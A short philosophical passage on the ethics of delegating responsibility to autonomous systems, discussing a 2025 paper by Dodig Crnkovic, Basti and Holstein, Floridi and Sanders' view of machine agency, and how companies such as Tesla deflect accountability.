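*Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Dodig Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein, 2025) treats responsibility as a role within a larger system, which people and machines can share. This is harmless if it means that engineers should give some safety tasks to the software. It is riskier if people think of responsibility as a fixed amount, because any share assigned to the machine would then reduce the company's. Responsibility needn't be divided this way, since two people who push a third off a roof are each fully responsible for his death.

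Floridi and Sanders answer the worry by saying that a machine can be the source of a harm while its designers remain responsible for having built it. This works in theory, but it depends on people distinguishing two senses of "accountable", and a company's lawyers would have every reason to blur them. Still, avoiding the phrase "moral agent" wouldn't protect anyone either. When Tesla wanted to deny responsibility in 2016, it said that the customer was in control, not that the car had made the decision.
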